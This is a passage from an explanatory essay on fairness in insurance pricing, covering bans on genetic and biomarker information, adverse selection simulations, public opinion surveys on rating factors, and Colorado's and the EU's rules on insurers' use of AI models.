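The figures in the table assume that every customer knows their polygenic indexes. Few do now, although tens of millions of people have bought home genetic tests and companies sell disease risk reports for less than $150. Azevedo and colleagues also calculated results for smaller shares of customers. If 10 percent knew their indexes, there would be little selection however accurate the indexes became. At 50 percent, selection would threaten single-disease policies with either future index. Policies covering several diseases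 would fall just short of Hendren's danger zone on the lower estimate of accuracy and inside it on the upper one.

An insurance market may survive a wide spread of risk, because people may ignore what they know or want insurance badly enough to pay extra. So the researchers also simulated supply and demand for a policy covering heart conditions, using American survey data on health and attitudes to risk. They set the model so that about 30 percent of people would buy cover if nobody had genetic information. That share fell to 21.4 percent when customers knew their present-day indexes. When customers knew their future indexes, nobody bought cover under either estimate of the indexes' accuracy. The researchers warn that a different model could give different results. Their model assumes that customers combine all the information about their risk correctly, which seems optimistic, though a testing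 company or an online calculator could do it for them.

Evidence from existing bans is more reassuring, but it is a poor guide to that future. Florida has barred life and long-term care insurers from using genetic results since 2020. According to the California Assembly Committee on Insurance, life insurers haven't left the state in significant numbers, and premiums haven't risen disproportionately. Insurers reply that most claims on life policies come many years after the sale. They also can't raise a policy's price after selling it, so they may discover a mistake only when it is too late to correct. Florida's experience is consistent with adverse selection being harmless, but also with few customers having useful genetic forecasts yet.

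Lifting the ban wouldn't preserve the present pool either. For a policy that pays $100,000 for prostate cancer before 65, the average expected claim in the standard class is about $5,200. On the lower estimate of future accuracy, a man at the 5th percentile of risk would have an expected claim of $400, and one at the 95th percentile would have $16,500. The present price depends on both the men and their insurers not knowing the index, so this is another case of the loss Hirshleifer described.

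Azevedo and colleagues conclude that a simple ban can leave everyone worse off than some other policy would, because parts of the market may collapse. They suggest looking to other markets with selection problems, where governments have provided insurance themselves or managed competition between insurers. But many governments would find it hard to justify requiring people to buy critical illness insurance, which is a useful supplement but not a basic need.

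### Forecasts that don't come from a genetic test

A ban on genetic information has to define "genetic", and new tests make this harder. Doctors can now test blood for proteins linked to Alzheimer's disease, which can build up years before symptoms appear. The Alzheimer's Impact Movement, an American campaign group, cites a survey in which 91 percent of Americans said they would take a simple test of this kind before they had symptoms.

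American law treats a blood test for Alzheimer's biomarkers differently from an APOE test, though both can warn a healthy person about the disease. In Penn LDI's *Biomarker Tests and Gaps in Legal Protection* (2026), the bioethicist Emily Largent explains that GINA protects predictive information only if it is genetic, while disability law generally assumes that a person already has symptoms. A healthy person with a positive blood test therefore has less protection than someone with a gene variant that raises risk or someone who is already ill.

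Illinois tried to close this gap in 2026 by extending its genetic privacy law to biomarkers, which are measurable signs of what is happening in the body. LegiScan's *IL SB2886* (2026) lists the bill as a public act from 24 July. According to Inside Privacy's *Illinois expands genetic privacy law to biomarkers*, the extension takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets people sue for $2,500 over a negligent violation or $15,000 over an intentional or reckless one. It also protects job applicants and employees.

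The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2886*, in the version the state's Senate passed, bans the use of biomarkers in underwriting accident and health insurance but exempts most long-term care policies. The ban matters less than it might seem to, because federal law already stops most health insurers from pricing by health, while long-term care insurers have an obvious interest in knowing who will develop dementia. People who test positive also have a clear reason to buy long-term care insurance.

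California considered the same extension and rejected it. An early version of AB 1798 included biomarkers, but the committee removed them, reasoning that they show the body's present condition, while a gene shows only what may happen later. This distinction works for a blood test that diagnoses an infection but less well for proteins linked to Alzheimer's disease. Those proteins describe the brain now, but they matter to an insurer because of what they predict.

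Australia's definition includes the analysis of proteins, biomarkers or metabolites when the purpose is to detect genetic variants or predict a future disease. An Alzheimer's blood test in a healthy person would seem to qualify. Read literally, the definition might also cover an ordinary cholesterol test, since doctors use it to predict heart disease. Treasury Ministers' *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026) says insurers can go on using signs, symptoms and diagnosed diseases, but high cholesterol in a healthy person doesn't clearly fit any of these. The government may need to change the definition, which it can do by regulation.

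An insurer may also be able to forecast disease without a special test. In 2025 Artem Shmatko and colleagues described Delphi-2M, an AI model that predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from the sequence of a person's past diagnoses and facts such as sex, weight, smoking and drinking. They trained it on about 400,000 people from the UK Biobank and tested it on 1.9 million Danes. For many diseases it did about as well as existing models that each predict only one. It doesn't use DNA, so a ban on genetic tests wouldn't normally stop an insurer from using a similar model on an applicant's medical records.

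Such models could make genetic bans both less costly and less useful. If medical records reveal part of the risk that a polygenic index would show, customers have less private knowledge to exploit, but people with risky genes lose some of their protection. Azevedo and colleagues doubt that this will happen quickly. They note that better statistical models have only modestly improved predictions of heart disease since 1998, and that many biological markers become informative only once an illness has begun. A polygenic index is available from birth, so a 35-year-old with an almost empty medical record can already learn about their risk from it.

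Some forecasts will combine genetic data with other medical data. A Dutch research group is working to predict when Huntington's disease will begin, and its predictions may draw on the gene, brain scans, blood tests and medical examinations. Rensink and colleagues ask whether a law that protects genetic information would cover such a prediction. An insurer that removed the gene from the model could still recover part of its effect from the scans and blood tests, as with any trait that has good proxies.

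### Whether genes deserve special treatment

Genetic exceptionalism is the view that genetic information needs more protection than other facts about health. Lara defended it in California by arguing that a gene most often indicates "a remote chance of future diseases" rather than a risk anyone can reasonably expect. This is a good reason to distrust a surcharge based on a weak test. But the argument gets weaker as tests improve, and under the upper estimates in the UK Biobank study, the chances of disease that tests forecast would be far from remote. Insurers lose little by ignoring tests that predict little. A ban on using highly predictive tests would protect people from much larger differences in price, but Lara's argument would no longer support it.

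The Californian committee raised the issue of ancestry, which state law already bars life insurers from using against customers. Some genetic variants are more common in particular ethnic groups, and a variant may be associated with a disease only because the group that carries it more often is poorer or receives worse care. Charging carriers more would then be proxy discrimination. Polygenic indexes are also less accurate for people who aren't of European descent, because most of the data behind them comes from people who are. These are strong objections to many current genetic scores, but postcodes and credit records can also act as proxies for ethnicity.

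People can't control their genes, but they can't control some other causes of illness either. Suppose Ann has a gene that doubles her expected claims from 1,000 to 2,000, and Ben's expected claims are also 2,000 because of a childhood infection. If the law bans the use of Ann's genetic information, the insurer might group her with nine people whose expected claims are 1,000 each and charge all ten 1,100. The insurer can still use Ben's medical record, which shows his infection, so it charges him 2,000. Ann and Ben have the same risk and neither chose it, but only Ann pays 900 less because of the ban. Someone who supports the ban because Ann was unlucky has the same reason to help Ben.

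A better reason to distinguish Ann's case from Ben's is that people may avoid genetic tests if insurers can use the results. Ben's infection is on record whatever insurers do, but Ann can decide not to be tested. If a bad result would cost her money, she may go without information that could save her life. This argument applies equally to an Alzheimer's blood test, or to any other optional test on a healthy person, so it supports protecting predictive tests in general, as Australia has partly done, rather than giving DNA special status. It could even extend to models that use ordinary medical records, if people started avoiding their doctors to stop insurers from using worrying findings in their forecasts.

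A law that covered every forecast about a healthy person would come close to imposing community rating in markets where people are free not to buy. A legislature could limit some of the harm by barring all health forecasts, genetic or not, for policies up to the size of an ordinary mortgage, and letting insurers use them above that. Rensink and colleagues point out that life insurance is often a condition of getting a mortgage, which makes a moderate amount of it more like a basic good than an investment. People who knew they were at high risk would still tend to buy as much as the threshold allowed, and if forecasts became as accurate as the upper estimates, low-risk people might leave even this smaller pool unless they needed the cover to buy a home.

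## Who decides what is a fair price, and what the public accepts

Legislatures have decided whether life insurers may use genetic tests, but they don't make most choices about insurance prices. A data scientist picks a measure of error, an actuary picks the variables, and a manager decides how closely the premium should follow the prediction. People who agree on what a fair price is can still disagree about who has the authority to set it.

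### Modellers and members

Modellers sometimes settle questions of fairness themselves. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* defends sufficiency as a test of prices, and the same researchers then used that test to audit insurance products in Switzerland. They argued for their choice openly, and modellers are well placed to find out whether prices pass a test. But statistical skill gives them no special authority on whether private insurers owe people anything beyond chance solidarity.

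The members of a pool have a stronger claim, since they pay for it. In a mutual insurer, which its customers own, they could vote on the pricing rule, but the result would depend on when they voted. In the earlier group of a hundred people, ten expect medical costs of 12,000 a year and ninety expect 2,000. If they voted before anyone knew who the ten were, most would probably choose the common premium of 3,000. Once they knew, the ninety could each save 1,000 a year by voting the ten out. People whom the pool had already turned away would have no vote.

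### What Americans think car insurers may use

*Which Data Fairly Differentiate* (Kiviat, 2021) reports a February 2019 survey of 1,095 American adults. Respondents rated how fair it would be for a car insurer, and for a lender, to use each of 16 kinds of information. They read that the company's analysis had found each kind useful for predicting claims or missed payments, and that the insurer would charge likely claimants more or might refuse to insure them.

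Three-quarters of respondents thought it fair for a car insurer to use speeding tickets, but only 36 percent thought it fair to use credit records. For lenders, 68 percent accepted the use of credit records and only 33 percent accepted the use of speeding tickets.

Whether people can control a factor doesn't explain all of these answers. People choose their groceries, the websites they visit and what they post on social media, yet respondents ranked all three near the bottom as factors for pricing car insurance, alongside race and sex. Half accepted a device that records hard braking and sharp turns, but only about 30 percent accepted one that records where or when someone drives.

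Kiviat also asked people to explain some of their answers. Those who called a practice fair mostly said that the information was related to claims, and they usually meant that they could see why it was related, not just that statistics showed a link. Those who called it unfair most often objected that it lumped together people who had acted for very different reasons. One respondent wrote of night driving, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer." Respondents mentioned lack of control as one of the differences that a category could hide.

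People therefore want a causal explanation, but they may accept one that is wrong. Some respondents thought that people who are responsible with credit are also responsible drivers. The research on home insurance in Washington suggests instead that credit scores predict who files a claim after damage. Companies can also promote the explanation that suits them, as insurers did when they presented credit scores to policymakers as a sign of responsibility.

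The Insurance Research Council's *IRC Survey Finds Support for the Use of Insurance Rating Factors* reports more favourable answers from 1,500 American adults in May 2023. Majorities called all 19 home insurance factors and 11 of the 14 car insurance factors fair. The exceptions were education (45 percent), sex (42 percent) and marital status (41 percent). Seventy-five percent approved of using data from telematics devices, compared with 50 percent for the most popular kind of data in Kiviat's survey. Insurers support the council, and opinion may have changed in the four years between the surveys. Wording could also matter, since Kiviat's respondents had just read that an insurer might turn people away.

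### When people accept a subsidy

Dixon and Anderson (2024), in *Public Attitudes Toward Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Sharing in Insurance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, asked American adults about health, life, car and flood insurance. Bell (2024), reporting on the study for the insurance trade press, gives the sample as 867. Support for higher health premiums varied enormously with the reason for them:

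| Reason for a higher health premium | Support |
|---|---|
| Certain genetic disorders | 6% |
| Age, sex, race, past illness or exposure to pollution | Under 30% each |
| Obesity | About 45% |
| Smoking, heavy drinking or illegal drug use | About 60% or more |

The figure for genetic disorders comes from Claims Journal (2024), which also reports similar answers for term life insurance. Dixon and Anderson conclude that people accept a factor more readily when individuals control it and when it bears directly on the insured risk. Kiviat's results suggest that people want both conditions met, since drivers control their shopping habits but those habits seem to have nothing to do with accidents.

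Views on flood insurance were more mixed. About two-thirds of respondents supported higher premiums for homes at higher risk, but fewer than 40 percent did if the owner had a low income and few assets. More than half also preferred a plan in which owners in low-risk areas paid $500 or $1,000 more to reduce premiums in high-risk areas. If everyone answered both questions, at least a sixth supported both higher premiums for riskier homes and a subsidy. These answers are consistent if people want premiums to reflect only part of the difference in risk.

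Zhang and colleagues read the study as evidence that the public prefers a middle ground, with some cross-subsidy but prices that broadly reflect risk. That reading fits flood insurance better than health insurance, where most people seem to want the whole pool to share the cost of a genetic disorder but drug users to pay more. A regulator couldn't satisfy both wishes by using the same α for every trait.

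### Prices for men and women in five countries

*Unisex Insurance Pricing* (Schmeiser, Störmer and Wagner, 2014) reports a survey of 5,108 people in Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Switzerland, about 1,000 in each country. It took place in the summer of 2011, a few months after the *Test-Achats* ruling. Respondents first rated the use of various pricing factors from 1 (do not agree) to 5 (agree completely). They then saw example premiums for a man and a woman and rated the difference from 1 (too high) to 4 (acceptable). The midpoints of the two scales are 3 and 2.5.

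| Insurance | Sex with the worse price | Using sex: women's rating | Using sex: men's rating | Price difference: women's rating | Price difference: men's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Men | 3.32 | 3.18 | 2.61 | 2.41 |
| Life | Men | 3.03 | 2.99 | 2.18 | 2.09 |
| Health | Women | 2.11 | 2.67 | 2.26 | 2.61 |
| Annuities | Women | 2.00 | 2.23 | 2.05 | 2.50 |

On average, men and women each gave more favourable ratings where their own sex got the better price, though their ratings for life insurance barely differed. Self-interest can't fully explain these views, because women thought the difference in life insurance prices was too high even though it benefited them.

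Schmeiser and colleagues conclude that most consumers accept sex-based pricing in principle but object to the size of the resulting price differences. This overstates acceptance for health insurance and annuities, where both men and women rated it below the midpoint of the scale. An average near the midpoint can also result from sharply divided opinions. The study used the same example premiums in every country, converted at current exchange rates, so many respondents were judging prices they would not have faced.

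The British were the most willing to accept risk-based pricing and the French the least. British women and men gave average ratings of 3.67 and 3.78 to using a customer's health to price health insurance, while French women and men gave 2.48 and 2.69. Schmeiser and colleagues suggest that each country's welfare system shapes these attitudes. Age-based health premiums scored above the midpoint in all five countries, although fewer than 30 percent of Americans in the RAND study supported them.

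### What a majority can settle

Public opinion matters partly because a pricing rule has to last. If most voters think a rule is unfair, they can elect legislators who will repeal it, and customers may look for ways around it. Surveys therefore help show whether a rule is legitimate, meaning that people will accept it and the authority of whoever made it.

Surveys can't establish that a pricing rule is fair. About 45 percent of respondents supported charging obese people more for health insurance. If another 6 percent of respondents changed their minds, a majority would support it, but people would have no more control over their weight. A majority can also gain at a minority's expense. In a pool of a hundred people, for example, ninety healthy members would gain by voting out the other ten.

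Opinions also change with information. Ferrario and Stantcheva (2025) found that abstract messages about efficiency or equity had little effect on Americans' views of health insurance in 2019, but that specific information about Medicare and Medicaid significantly increased support for government-provided insurance in 2025, including among Republicans. Those experiments concerned public provision, not premiums, though opinions about premiums may change just as easily.

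The reasons people give can be more useful than the percentages. One respondent noticed that shift workers and drug dealers both drive at night, which is a real flaw in night driving as a category, regardless of how many other people raised it.

### Competition or a common rule

Supporters of leaving prices to actuaries and competition argue that insurers know which variables predict losses and lose money when they misjudge them. *Triple-I Defends Risk-Based Pricing as Key to Affordable Insurance* (2025) reports that the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, argues in a brief that risk-based pricing keeps insurers solvent and protects low-risk customers from subsidising riskier ones. In an expert survey described in Vehicle Service Pros' *Survey*, most respondents rejected premium caps, subsidies and limits on the use of sex or credit scores as ways to make car insurance affordable.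 They strongly favoured prices based on accident risk and set by competition.

Legislators should hear from experts on whether a restriction will damage a market, since the Kentucky and New Hampshire reforms show that legislators can misjudge this. But whether low-risk customers should subsidise others is a moral question, and we can't tell from competition how many people would support such a subsidy if everyone had to contribute.

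As earlier examples showed, an insurer that charges everyone 4,000 will lose customers who can pay 3,000 elsewhere. Some of them may sincerely favour risk solidarity, but each would pay at least 1,000 more a year by staying, and one customer alone can do almost nothing to hold the pool together.

A homeowner can therefore support a $500 subsidy in a survey and still switch to an insurer that doesn't charge it. They may want a rule that binds everyone, which no single insurer can offer. A law created the disaster scheme that Chalkias and colleagues studied, so the scheme could spread its levy across all policyholders.

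Another reason for legislation, given by the legal scholar Rick Swedloff, is that pricing with AI erodes existing protections. As models find more proxies for a banned trait, a ban will gradually weaken unless someone updates it. Legislators are open to lobbying and, as Pantin feared, may prefer premiums to taxes because voters notice premiums less. But legislators can bind every insurer at once, and voters can remove them from office.

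### Colorado's test of outcomes

Colorado has tried to deal with proxies directly. *Senate Bill 21-169*, which the governor signed in July 2021, forbids unfair discrimination based on race, sex, disability and several other traits. It covers marketing and claims handling as well as pricing, and it applies to models that use external consumer data, such as credit scores, shopping habits and social media activity.

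Under the law, an insurer's use of such data is unfair if the data are correlated with a protected trait, their use leads to a disproportionately bad outcome for people with that trait, and that outcome exceeds "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes losses. Suppose a model makes Black drivers pay 150 a year more on average, and their claims are 100 higher. The law would probably allow 100 of the difference and leave the other 50 open to challenge. If their claims were 150 higher, it would probably allow the whole difference, even if past discrimination had caused it.

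The law therefore constrains outputs but leaves insurers much freedom over inputs. It combines a list of protected traits with actuarial fairness as a defence. It doesn't require risk solidarity, and supporters of the duty not to compound injustice would want it to do more.

The law's strictness will depend on the tests regulators adopt. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023) dates the first draft of the testing regulation to 27 September 2023. Because the law doesn't require insurers to ask customers their race, life insurers would have had to estimate it. They would then have compared approval rates between groups and checked whether any statistically significant gap was at least five percentage points.

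Errors in those estimates could hide a real gap. Suppose an insurer approves 90 percent of white applicants and 80 percent of Black applicants. If three in ten people in each estimated group actually belong to the other, the measured rates will be 87 and 83 percent. The ten-point gap will appear to be four points, which is below the threshold.

ACLI, the life insurers' trade body, later drafted its own version of the testing rule. In a letter about that draft, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) supported Colorado's aim of preventing unfair discrimination and advised on how to design the tests. But ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the state still had not adopted any testing rules when it reissued its guidance on 10 June 2026. Until it does, insurers don't have to describe such tests in their annual reports.

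### Rules about how insurers manage their models

Colorado has made more progress on governance. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended requirements for life insurers to car and health insurers from October 2025. An insurer that uses external data must keep an inventory of the models, monitor how they perform and have its board oversee them. It must also give customers enough information to act on an adverse decision. An officer must sign an annual report confirming compliance, or the insurer must submit a plan to correct its failures.

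The regulation focuses on race, although the law protects many other traits. According to Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Division of Insurance Takes Next Steps to Expand AI-Related Governance*, a proposed amendment would have removed that limit, but the final text kept it. The 2021 law also keeps the documents insurers submit confidential, so customers have to rely on the regulator to judge whether a model is fair.

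Other American states mostly rely on guidance. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. Under the bulletin, each company should have a written programme for managing its AI systems, including those it buys from other firms, and existing laws against unfair discrimination still apply. The bulletin covers how insurers govern AI but doesn't define a fair price, so in practice it supports each state's existing combination of actuarial fairness and protected traits.

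The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also mainly sets rules for governance. It classifies AI systems for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance as high-risk, but not those for car or home insurance. Companies must manage the risks of these systems, examine their data for bias, keep records and provide human oversight. Before using a system, insurers must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

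The Act doesn't specify how closely a premium should follow expected loss, so it is compatible with any of the four positions. Under strict conditions, it lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. This provision is especially useful to those who would predict accurately and correct the price afterwards. An insurer could use such data to find a proxy effect, but under the *Test-Achats* ruling it still couldn't charge men and women different prices.
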